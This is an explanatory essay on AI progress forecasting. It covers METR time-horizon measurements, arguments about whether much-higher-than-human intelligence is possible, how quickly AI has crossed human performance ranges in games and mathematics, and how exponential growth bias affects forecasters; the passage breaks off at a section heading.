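Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the past year's scores for Anthropic's released models could fit a one-off jump at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. Adding unreleased models rules that out and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. The internet commenter dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, fits the fuller data quite well with a jump at Mythos plus a rate of progress 1.63 times as fast as before. If so, progress has accelerated, but part of the apparent doubling was a one-time gain.

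*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three links: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. METR's findings make the first link look much stronger to Davidson, because a moderate rise in capability led to a large rise in labour. Evidence on the second link is more limited. Reaching double speed mostly through extra labour rules out very tight computing bottlenecks, such as a σ of 0.5 with equal weights, but a bottleneck could still appear later. Some algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, which would slow the loop if computing power stopped growing. On the third link, AI progress seems to have become somewhat easier for reasons other than extra effort, such as gains from reinforcement learning.

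Davidson concludes that full automation of AI research is probably closer than it seemed, but that an intelligence explosion afterwards is only moderately more likely and "far from inevitable". Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. These positions are compatible because Cotra's forecast depends on the compounding that Davidson doubts.

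More scores would help show whether the pace is constant or still rising, but it would take time. The recent trend in METR's data is about 29 AECI points a year, compared with about 15 before. At a constant pace, the score of Anthropic's best model would rise by 14.5 points in the next six months. If the pace instead rose smoothly, doubling again over a year, the gain would be about 17 points. Scores for what seem to be two versions of the same model differ by more than 1.5 points, so a gap of less than three could easily go unnoticed. The gains after a full year, 29 and 42 points, would be much easier to tell apart.

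Other data could give an answer sooner. If Anthropic reported gains from better algorithms separately from gains from more computing power, outsiders could see whether the algorithmic gains were still speeding up. Careful measurements of output with each new model would show whether an extra point of capability adds more research labour than it used to, and whether it adds the roughly 15 percent that Cunningham and colleagues calculate the loop needs. Records of how long researchers wait for chips would reveal a computing bottleneck before it appeared in the scores. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details. The company could publish them, along with its estimates of algorithmic progress, once they were too old to help its competitors.

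## Where human minds sit on the scale of possible intelligence

A feedback loop, however strong, can carry AI far beyond human intelligence only if much higher intelligence is possible. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that it is, using two diagrams. The first shows intelligence as people encounter it in everyday life, on a line from the village idiot to Einstein. The second starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee, places the village idiot and Einstein close together just beyond them, and extends far past Einstein. Yudkowsky adds that a chimpanzee couldn't tell the two people apart.

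When Yudkowsky showed the longer scale at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky had been picturing something like a Jupiter-sized computer at that end. He conceded that such machines come from science fiction and that generalising from fiction is a fallacy, so they illustrate the claim but are not evidence for it.

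In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom took up the comparison and suggested that Einstein is probably closer in intelligence to the village idiot than to a superintelligence, a mind that vastly outperforms the best humans in nearly every field. If so, going from human to superintelligence would be a cognitive scale shift, a change in ability that is large compared with the whole human range, as the change from ape to human was.

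### The argument behind the diagram

The reasoning has three steps:

1. People learn what "stupid" and "clever" mean by dealing with other people, so they have seen only human variation.
2. All humans have nearly the same brain. Einstein's may have differed from the village idiot's by a few genetic "engine tweaks", as Yudkowsky puts it, whereas a chimpanzee's differs in design.
3. Evolution built the human brain under limits that don't apply to machines, so there is no reason to think that the best human is near the best possible mind.

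Yudkowsky's evidence for the second step is that Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Mice have these parts too, as a reader noted in the comments on the original post (*Did Hofstadter explain the remark?*), so sharing them can't show that two humans are close together and a chimpanzee far away. Genetic differences are better evidence for this. Two people differ at roughly one letter of DNA in a thousand, while a person and a chimpanzee differ at about one in a hundred.

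The third step has more support. Human brains evolved for hunting and for arguing over who gets the meat, and Yudkowsky finds it remarkable that anyone can use one for physics. Multiplying two three-digit numbers mentally takes full concentration, even with trillions of synapses at work. In an online question-and-answer session, *Science AMA series*, Bostrom described humans as probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", who filled that role because they got there first. Technology changes much faster than genes, so a species just clever enough to start a civilisation will build one long before evolution can make it much cleverer.

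Calling humans the "stupidest possible" species that could build a civilisation probably goes too far. Civilisation also needed things other than intelligence, such as a climate that allowed farming, and our ancestors may have been more intelligent than necessary before those conditions arose. But the argument only requires that there was no reason for evolution to stop at the best possible brain, which is clearly true.

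### Evidence from evolution

Human brains are about three and a half times as large as those of chimpanzees. Both have the same main regions, though humans have proportionally more of the cortex that combines information from different senses. The two lineages separated six or seven million years ago, only about 3 percent of the time that mammals have existed. Today there are over eight billion people and at most a few hundred thousand wild chimpanzees, whose survival depends largely on human decisions. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* describes this contrast as the usual evidence that AI could also change abruptly.

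Yudkowsky used the fossil record more carefully in the 2013 paper that compared AI with Fermi's reactor. If each gain in intelligence required exponentially more natural selection than the last, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken far longer than the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it didn't take even ten times as long. Yudkowsky calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", but it is evidence against the idea that further gains were becoming prohibitively hard just as brains reached the human level. It doesn't rule out that happening somewhat above the human level.

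Brain size alone is a poor guide to intelligence, since a sperm whale's brain is about five times as large as a human's. The comparison with chimpanzees supports the more modest claim that a fairly small change to a brain can have enormous effects.

### Evidence from engineering

Many of the limits on brains don't apply to machines. Bostrom lists the main differences in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, a book passage that the research group AI Impacts republished.

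| Feature | Human brain | Digital hardware and software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of one basic element | Up to about 200 signals a second | About 2 billion operations a second |
| Speed of internal signals | Up to 120 metres a second | Up to the speed of light |
| Size | Under 100 billion neurons, limited by the skull and energy supply | A warehouse or more |
| Working memory | Four or five items | Far larger |
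| Copying | Each child starts from scratch and learns for years | Exact copies, with skills intact |

Signal speed limits the size of a brain as well as its pace. If any two parts of a mind must be able to exchange a message and a reply within 10 milliseconds, the mind can be at most 60 centimetres across with nerve signals, or 1,500 kilometres across with signals that travel at the speed of light.

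Slow neurons also force the brain to do many things at once, because it can do only about a hundred steps in a row each second. It can recognise a face in a second, but it can't do a long calculation in which each step depends on the previous one in that time.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares estimate how much faster a machine could think in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They assume that neurons fire at most 100 times a second, transistors switch at least a billion times a second, and reproducing the effect of one nerve signal takes a thousand transistor operations in a row. On these assumptions, a machine could still think 10,000 times as fast as a person and do a year's thinking in under an hour.

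This is an estimate of what physics allows. It leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires, although Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if that took many more than a thousand sequential steps. It also assumes that someone has found the right computations to run, since a pocket calculator also has fast transistors but is superhuman only at arithmetic.

### Faster, more numerous and better minds

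Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that is beyond humans in practice, even if it is no faster than they are. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, compares them to a baker who bakes a cake faster, bakes more cakes or bakes better ones.

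Different forms of superintelligence suit different tasks. Someone who thinks and types ten times as fast can find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately will be only a little quicker than one. But Bostrom argues that each form could eventually build the others, so they can all accomplish the same things. An AI that didn't start with a better kind of thinking could therefore still come to do what one that did could do.

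AI's advantages in speed and numbers are already easy to observe. Language models read and write much faster than people, companies run many copies of the same model, and teams of AI agents divide up research and programming. Current systems are further from Bostrom's picture of a billion copies that pool all their knowledge every hour. Copies mostly learn what another copy has worked out during a task from written notes or later training.

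Large numbers of researchers may also help less than they seem to. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* counted entries in four lists of major advances and reported that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, about as much as the number of scientists rose. This is weak evidence, because such lists have limited room. The commenter blamed the way science is organised, which AI might improve, rather than a shortage of easy ideas.

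Better thinking is the hardest of the three to identify. Chess programs beat every human, and would beat a committee of grandmasters, but they also examine millions of positions a second. When a large team of AI agents solves a problem that had defeated people, we can't tell from the solution whether the agents reasoned better or just tried more ideas. It is also unclear what it would mean to multiply the quality of a mind by ten, as one can multiply its speed.

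### A scale without a unit

The same difficulty affects the whole diagram, because intelligence has no agreed unit. IQ scores rank people against one another, so a score of 150 doesn't mean one and a half times as much intelligence as a score of 100. Yet some advocates of the singularity hypothesis expect machines 100 to 1,000 times as intelligent as humans. The philosopher David Chalmers discusses the possibility of a machine as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse.

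Thorstad grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea, but asks what claims of this size mean. The most advanced circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence rose in proportion, computers became about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which few people would accept. In chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. Thorstad doesn't insist on any one definition of intelligence, but wants advocates to choose one and show that a mind a thousand times more intelligent by that definition would have the powers they predict.

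Yudkowsky and Hofstadter may have had different scales in mind. Einstein and the village idiot have brains of similar design, but Einstein contributed far more to physics than almost everyone, while the village idiot and the chimpanzee contributed nothing. Similar brains therefore don't imply similar abilities. The evolutionary evidence further weakens Yudkowsky's position, because if small changes to a brain can have enormous effects, the small differences between human brains might have large effects too.

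Still, one can rank minds without measuring the distance between them. A mind that reasoned exactly as Einstein did, but 10,000 times as fast, with a perfect memory and the ability to copy itself, would do at least as well as Einstein on every intellectual task and far better on any with a deadline. So the claim that there is room above humans survives the objection, but the claim that humans occupy a "small dot" does not, at least until someone specifies what the scale measures.

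### Brains or culture

The comparison with chimpanzees also assumes that brains explain the difference in power. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes much of it to culture. People inherit tools, techniques and ideas that no individual could have invented alone, and each generation adds a little. In an experiment by Esther Herrmann and colleagues, published in 2007, two-and-a-half-year-old children did about as well as chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantities and causes, but much better at learning a solution by watching someone else. If the main human advantage is copying one another, a slightly better brain may add much less power than the gap between cities and forest nests suggests.

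But toddlers have most of their mental development ahead of them, so the experiment is weak evidence of how adults compare. Culture also depends on brains that can absorb it. Chimpanzees raised in human homes have learned some signs and how to use some tools, but none has learned engineering.

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argues that AI will probably improve gradually. He says, in a passage quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, that evolution was not primarily selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the accumulation of culture. Simple changes might therefore have made them much better at all three, and progress looked sudden when evolution began to favour those abilities. AI developers, by contrast, aim for useful abilities from the start and should pick up the easy gains along the way. A reply in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other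 animals)* accepts that such changes probably existed but asks whether human developers would overlook similar ones in AI. If they might, AI could still improve abruptly. The answer affects how quickly AI might improve, but not how far beyond human intelligence it could go.

Culture may help machines more than it helps people. AI systems absorb a large part of humanity's written knowledge in training, and can pass on skills by copying files. If the human advantage came from sharing what individuals learn, minds that share more quickly and accurately could achieve more without reasoning any better individually.

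Machines would still have to learn things that nobody has written down. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* quotes the neuroscientist and entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins, who argues that intelligence comes largely from experience and training, which take time even for a machine. It replies that a machine could learn from billions of copies at once and spread the lessons almost immediately. This works well for skills that copies can practise in parallel, but less well when the lesson comes from a single experiment that lasts a year.

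### Whether human understanding is already universal

The physicist David Deutsch rejects the idea that humans are one point on a long scale of intelligence. His argument builds on the fact that, above a low threshold of complexity, every general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that any other can, given enough time and memory. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people crossed a similar threshold for understanding, so a person could understand anything that any mind could explain. On his view, another mind could surpass ours only in speed and memory, and people can extend both with tools. Deutsch therefore sees no reason to treat AI as fundamentally different from other technologies, since "we already have billions of humans".

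If Deutsch is right, the step from chimpanzee to human crossed a threshold that can be crossed only once. AI could then never be to people what people are to chimpanzees, and Bostrom's quality superintelligence could not exist as a fundamentally different kind of mind.

Speed and memory could still make an enormous practical difference. A computer that performs a thousand operations a second is universal, so in principle it can run any program that a modern AI chip runs. But a chip that performs a million billion operations a second does as much work in one second as the slower machine does in about 32,000 years, so only the faster machine is useful for running a large language model. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* makes a similar argument in reply to Deutsch, saying that speed, copying and shared goals would be transformative by themselves.

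Deutsch's premise is also open to doubt. Computer scientists can prove that a machine is universal, but nobody has a comparable proof about human understanding. People can check a long written argument line by line, but they can keep only four or five items in mind at once. Bostrom suggests that a mind with a larger working memory might intuitively grasp relationships that humans can only work through laboriously. Deutsch could call this a difference in memory, but if it allowed a machine to find ideas that no person would find in a lifetime, the label would matter little to a forecaster.

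### Room above humans and the speed of progress

Katja Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, shows that even if all humans are close together on the diagram, it doesn't follow that AI will pass them very quickly, although many people draw that conclusion. In her analogy, a yard is full of rocket cars that look almost identical, but some go hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. The slow ones already have the design of a fast car, with faults such as a broken fuel tank that a mechanic might fix in an afternoon. Someone's first car built from scratch lacks that design, so its builder can't expect the same sudden improvement on reaching two miles an hour, and getting from there to a rocket car could take two centuries.

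The cleverest people may have better-working copies of a brain design that everyone shares. Grace points out that harmful mutations could produce a wide spread of human ability no matter how hard it is to design a better brain. The similarity between a dull brain and a brilliant one is therefore weak evidence of how much work AI developers need to do to get from one level to the other. A dead person's brain can also closely resemble a living one, and that resemblance doesn't imply that AI would progress quickly from the abilities of the dead to those of the living.

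Grace still thinks that AI far beyond human ability is likely, and the point about mutations gives some support to the idea that intelligence can exceed ours. If such mutations hold everyone back to some degree, a person with none of them might be cleverer than anyone who has ever lived, so even the human design may not have reached its limit. But AI could take either months or centuries to reach higher levels of intelligence. The time it needs to go from the weakest human performance to the best has to be estimated from its record on particular tasks.

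## How quickly AI has moved through the range of human ability

If the weakest and best humans are close together in ability, AI should need little time to get from one level to the other. AI Impacts checked this in 2020 by collecting the dates when AI reached each level at several tasks. In board games, AI took decades to go from the weakest human level to the best.

### From beginner to champion

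The chess figures come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), written mainly by Katja Grace. Two companion pages, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), cover Go and checkers. AI Impacts (2020) also lists a result for image recognition.

| Task | Bottom of the range | Top of the range | Time to cross |
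| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human rating, 2006 | About 49 years |
| Checkers | Beginner, between 1956 and 1961 | Superhuman, 1994 | 33 to 38 years |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Superhuman, 2017 | Over 30 years |
| Image recognition | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

Chess has the most useful numbers because people and programs are rated on the same scale, Elo. A 1957 program played at about 800, a beginner's rating, though the evidence for that figure is thin. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, above 2882, the highest rating any person has ever achieved. Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove a higher rating. By 2020 the best program was rated 3558.

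These ratings imply that chess programs improved at similar rates within the human range (about 43 points a year) and above it (about 47). They took 49 years to cross the human range because it is wide. The best player is rated 2,082 points above a beginner, which under the Elo formula gives odds of about 160,000 to one in the best player's favor. That gap is three quarters of the distance from a beginner to the best program of 2020. The human range in chess therefore doesn't look like a small dot on the scale, though programs may still have a long way to go, since AI Impacts knows of no upper limit to chess performance.

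AI Impacts doesn't explain why image recognition went so much faster, but part of the reason is probably that its range starts with people who already have years of practice. A chess beginner has only just learned the rules, while an untrained adult taking an image test has spent a lifetime recognising objects and only has to learn the test's categories, such as breeds of dog. Researchers had worked on computer vision for decades before any program reached that level.

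The time AI takes to cross a range of ability is the width of the range divided by AI's speed of improvement, so a short crossing can come from a narrow range or from fast improvement. At 43 Elo points a year, a chess program's odds against a fixed opponent improve by about 28 percent annually. If those odds had improved tenfold each year, programs would have crossed the same range in just over five years.

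### Mathematics in fourteen months

AI scores have risen much faster on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI. When the hardest tier came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version and solved the last problem no AI had solved, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

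The size of this improvement is hard to judge because the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier are all at or near research level, so a small gain in ability could produce a large gain in score. If a high-jump test had twenty bars, all set between 2.00 and 2.05 metres, an athlete who improved by five centimetres could go from failing every jump to clearing every one. With the bars spread between one and three metres, the same improvement would barely change the score. AI took many years to reach this band near the top of human mathematics, then went through it in fourteen months.

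Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that every measure of AI ability has this problem, much as intelligence has no agreed unit. One more point on a benchmark can reflect a trivial gain in ability or an enormous one.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, which is useful because the scale can run from seconds to weeks. METR gives two reasons for this choice in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). AI agents seem to have more trouble stringing many steps together than carrying out any single step, and the time an expert needs for a task predicts well whether a model can do it.

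METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. AI models then attempt the same tasks several times each, and METR scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results:

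p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

- p is the model's chance of completing a task.
- t is the time that the task takes a person.
- h is the time horizon. When t equals h, p is one half.
- β sets how quickly the model's chances fall as tasks get longer.

A model with h = 2 hours and β = 1 would have a 50 percent chance of succeeding at a two-hour task, 80 percent at a half-hour task and 20 percent at an eight-hour task.

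The horizon measures how long a task takes people, not how long the AI works on it. When AI agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on individual tasks varies widely. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

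The models of 2019 and 2020 had time horizons of a few seconds. The table shows the horizons of later models. Its first four rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the last comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | Time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
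| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

Over the whole period from 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled every 196 days, or 3.6-fold growth a year. From 2024 onwards, they doubled every 89 days, or 17-fold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of these data, puts recent growth at roughly tenfold a year. It suggests that companies got a temporary boost from expanding reinforcement learning, and predicts a return to the older pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a large share of computing budgets. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when METR's doubling time was about 3.6 months, still tenfold growth a year.

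### Why the intervals are so wide

In early 2026, METR had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had timed people on five of them. The times for the other 26 were estimates. As models improve, their measured time horizons depend more and more on these few long tasks.

METR (2026) tested how much Claude Opus 4.6's horizon depends on the method used to estimate it. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the horizon from 12 hours to about 7, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of them. Treating every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success also lowered the horizon, to 9 hours, even though this could only improve the model's record. Occasional failures on easy tasks had made the original curve slope gently, which kept it higher for long tasks. Without those failures, the curve could drop more steeply.

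How long the tasks take humans is also uncertain. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80 percent of its own guesses are within a factor of four.

The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) found that different ways of handling the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. If METR overestimated every human time by half, every horizon would be too long by half, but the ratio between two models' horizons would stay the same. The individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, because a task that many people fail is harder than the successful times suggest.

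Changing the tasks affects the trend more. When METR expanded its task collection in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. ErnestScribbler also could not rule out that METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which could distort the doubling time itself.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Much of the rise from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet was within this easier range. The twelvefold rise over the following year was outside it, so it is more impressive.

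### When people stop being a useful yardstick

By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. None of its tasks took people longer than 30 hours, so a model that could do nearly all of them might have a horizon of two days or two months.

In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. But most of the human times behind this result are estimates.

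Timing people on such tasks is slow and expensive. Having three people attempt each of thirty week-long tasks would take 90 working weeks, and some attempts would fail, giving no completion time. Suitable tasks are also hard to find. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could divide them up. It needs single pieces of work in which each step depends on earlier ones, but most real projects that last weeks or months involve several people. Using estimated times instead has a limited effect on the trend, since a fourfold error amounts to about seven months of progress at the current pace, but it makes any particular horizon hard to trust.

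Human completion time is no use as a measure once AI does things that nobody has done. Dozens of people may have worked on an open mathematical problem for decades without solving it. One could record its human completion time as ten years, a thousand years or infinity, and there would be no basis in the data for choosing among them.

Chess avoided this difficulty because programs can play each other, so their ratings stayed meaningful after people could no longer compete with them. Most research has no such contest, and METR has begun to rely on expert judgement instead. For example, its staff graded evaluations that AI models had designed. None of the evaluations was useful, but the grades have improved. According to Faisal, every model was "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, while Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". Newsroom America reports that models still did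 worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Experts can grade work they could not do themselves, but only as long as they can still recognise which work is better.

### Expert at one task, unreliable at the next

AI models now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. But Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers complete in hours or days. Human ability is therefore not a single range, since a model can be above the top in mathematics and below the middle in debugging.

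AI performance is also uneven within a single company's research. *Research acceleration* (2026) presents OpenAI's data on its own use of AI agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents working without help completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models.

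Naam quantifies the gap between benchmarks and real work. With 80 percent reliability, AI completes tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's results give roughly 9 and 6 hours, which is 33 and 41 times as long. Part of this gap may arise because METR bases its task times on people who are new to the project. An employee who knows the code could do the same work much faster, so the same task would count as shorter inside a company. But METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a program can check, and AI agents do worse on messy work.

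METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the longest were a thousand times the shortest, and all doubled every 3.6 months, the shortest would reach the current length of the longest in three years. It would take longer if the shorter horizons grew more slowly, which is plausible. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It found no acceleration on another measure, which recent training had not targeted, though it had little earlier data for comparison.

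AI crosses the human range at different times for different tasks, so any single date for the crossing depends on which tasks are included. For the feedback loop, the relevant date is when AI can do the slowest essential part of AI research. For a translator or a programmer, that date may be much earlier.

### Narrow ranges or fast progress

METR's data suggest that the differences in ability among skilled professionals are small compared with AI's current pace. ErnestScribbler found that the spread in people's times is a factor of about 2.3, so a fairly slow professional takes about five times as long as a fairly fast one. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI's time horizon grows fivefold in about nine months. Within a year, AI could go from slightly worse than a company's weaker programmers at a given kind of task to better than its strong ones.

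But METR's professionals are a select group. They average about five years of relevant experience, and most have degrees from leading universities. An untrained person could not do most of these tasks, so the full range of human programming ability is far wider than fivefold.

The nine-month figure also depends heavily on investment. *METR Time Horizons* cites research by Whitfill and colleagues which found that the computing power used for AI historically grew three- to fourfold a year, and that time horizons grew at about the same rate. If horizons rise in proportion to computing power, going from one-hour tasks to forty-hour tasks would take about three years at the 196-day doubling time. It would have taken almost eleven years if computing power had doubled only every two years, even though the human range would be just as wide.

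The two growth rates may match partly by coincidence, and horizons have recently grown faster than computing power. But short crossings are hard to attribute to a narrow human range alone, because the range in chess that took 49 years to cross at one pace would have taken five at another. Forecasters who expect investment to level off should therefore expect AI to cross the remaining human ranges more slowly, unless AI's own contribution to research compensates for the slower growth in investment.

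## Whether skeptics anchor on ordinary human experience

People who doubt that AI will change very much usually give reasons, such as an expected slowdown in investment. According to the diagnosis, those reasons are secondary, and skeptics mainly anchor on ordinary life. This is plausible, because researchers have repeatedly found that people underestimate fast growth and keep their estimates too close to a starting figure. But those studies tested students, borrowers and people living on flood plains, not AI skeptics, and the errors that forecasters have made about AI only partly fit the diagnosis.

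### Underestimating exponential growth

In the best-known experiment, published in 1975, the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a series that grew by a constant percentage and asked them to continue it by intuition. In the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, for example, each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the number five steps later is about 22,000. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, summarised the result in a formula. People noticed the growth but typically applied less than a fifth of the true exponent. In the series above, someone who applied exactly a fifth would multiply by only 1.22 at each step and answer about 400.

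Economists call this tendency exponential growth bias. In 2009, Stango and Zinman looked for it in American household surveys that had asked people about a $1,000 loan repaid over a year. If the borrower pays back $1,200 in twelve equal instalments, the interest rate is about 35 percent, not the 20 percent someone might assume, because each payment reduces the debt and the borrower owes much less than $1,000 for most of the year. Almost everyone underestimated the rate. Households with larger errors borrowed more, saved less and benefited more from financial advice, even after Stango and Zinman allowed for other differences between them. Most participants in an experiment in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011) made a similar mistake about savings, expecting a retirement account to grow in a straight line for 40 years.

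People also underestimated exponential growth during the coronavirus epidemic, when the stakes were higher. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans how many cases the country had had on each of the previous five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). The average answers rose almost in a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth by 46 percent. Conservatives made a larger error than liberals, so the errors probably reflected what people had heard about the virus or wanted to believe, as well as their arithmetic.

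In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) asked 459 Swiss students about a hypothetical epidemic that grows from 974 cases to a million in 30 days. Each student saw one of four versions of the question.

| How the question described growth | What students estimated | Median answer | Correct answer | Share who underestimated growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
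| 26% a day | Cases after 30 days | 15,000 | About 1 million | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Cases after 30 days | 256,000 | About 1 million | 67% |
| 26% a day | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 21% |

Every row describes the same epidemic, but students did far better when asked when it would reach a million than when asked how large it would become. AI forecasters mostly work with the easier version. METR publishes doubling times, and surveys often ask researchers what year AI will be able to do something. If those researchers name a year that is decades too late, exponential growth bias is probably not the main cause.

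Some simple corrections also work. Lammers and colleagues found that a three-sentence warning, which mentioned that cases were doubling every three days, brought estimates closer to the true curve. In another of their studies, everyone knew the doubling time, but some participants were asked to estimate the number of cases at three-day intervals before giving a figure for day 15. Their final estimates were 2.7 times as high as those of people who estimated day 15 directly. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found smaller errors among those who knew more mathematics. Errors also shrank when the graph had a logarithmic scale, which turns steady exponential growth into a straight line. The 122 participants in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* likewise came close to the right answer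 on a logarithmic scale and fell well short on an ordinary one.

Expertise doesn't fully protect people from exponential growth bias. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* cites studies that found the bias even in people with an advanced education in mathematics. According to *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, a calculator fixes arithmetic errors but not errors about what to calculate, and people strongly overestimate their own accuracy. Still, a researcher who fits a curve to data on a logarithmic scale has removed most of the conditions that produce the bias. The researcher must still judge whether the growth will continue, and the experiments don't test that judgement.

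### Projecting the recent pace forward

In a 2001 essay, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made a related charge against forecasters in general. He argued that most people hold an "intuitive linear" view of history, in which the recent pace of change continues. If the pace instead doubles every ten years, the next thirty years would bring roughly 100 years of progress at today's pace, while a linear forecaster would expect only thirty.

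Linear forecasting is a different mistake from anchoring on human ability. Kurzweil's linear forecaster assumes progress will continue at its current speed, and so expects advances too late. Someone who anchors on human ability treats the best human as roughly the best possible mind, and so expects AI to stop improving at too low a level. People can make either mistake without the other. An engineer might extrapolate METR's time horizons correctly and still assume that they will level off once AI matches a good expert. A philosopher might accept that minds far above ours are possible but expect the first one in 500 years. A logarithmic chart would help only the philosopher, because the engineer already extrapolates the trend correctly.

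Kurzweil's remedy can also produce errors in the opposite direction. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes him as reasoning that each technology eventually flattens into an S-curve but a steeper one follows, so technology as a whole keeps growing exponentially. The historian Henry Adams made a similar extrapolation in 1909. He began with the doubling rate of coal extraction, extended it to technology and then to thought itself, and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams could imagine exponential growth, but he wrongly assumed it would never stop.

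The coronavirus epidemic shows how quickly an assumption of continued exponential growth can fail. The United States had about 200,000 cases at the end of March 2020. If that number had kept doubling every three days, it would have exceeded the country's population in little more than a month. Anyone who extended the curve would have been badly wrong by May, although people who expected linear growth had also been badly wrong in March.

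### Anchoring and remembered floods

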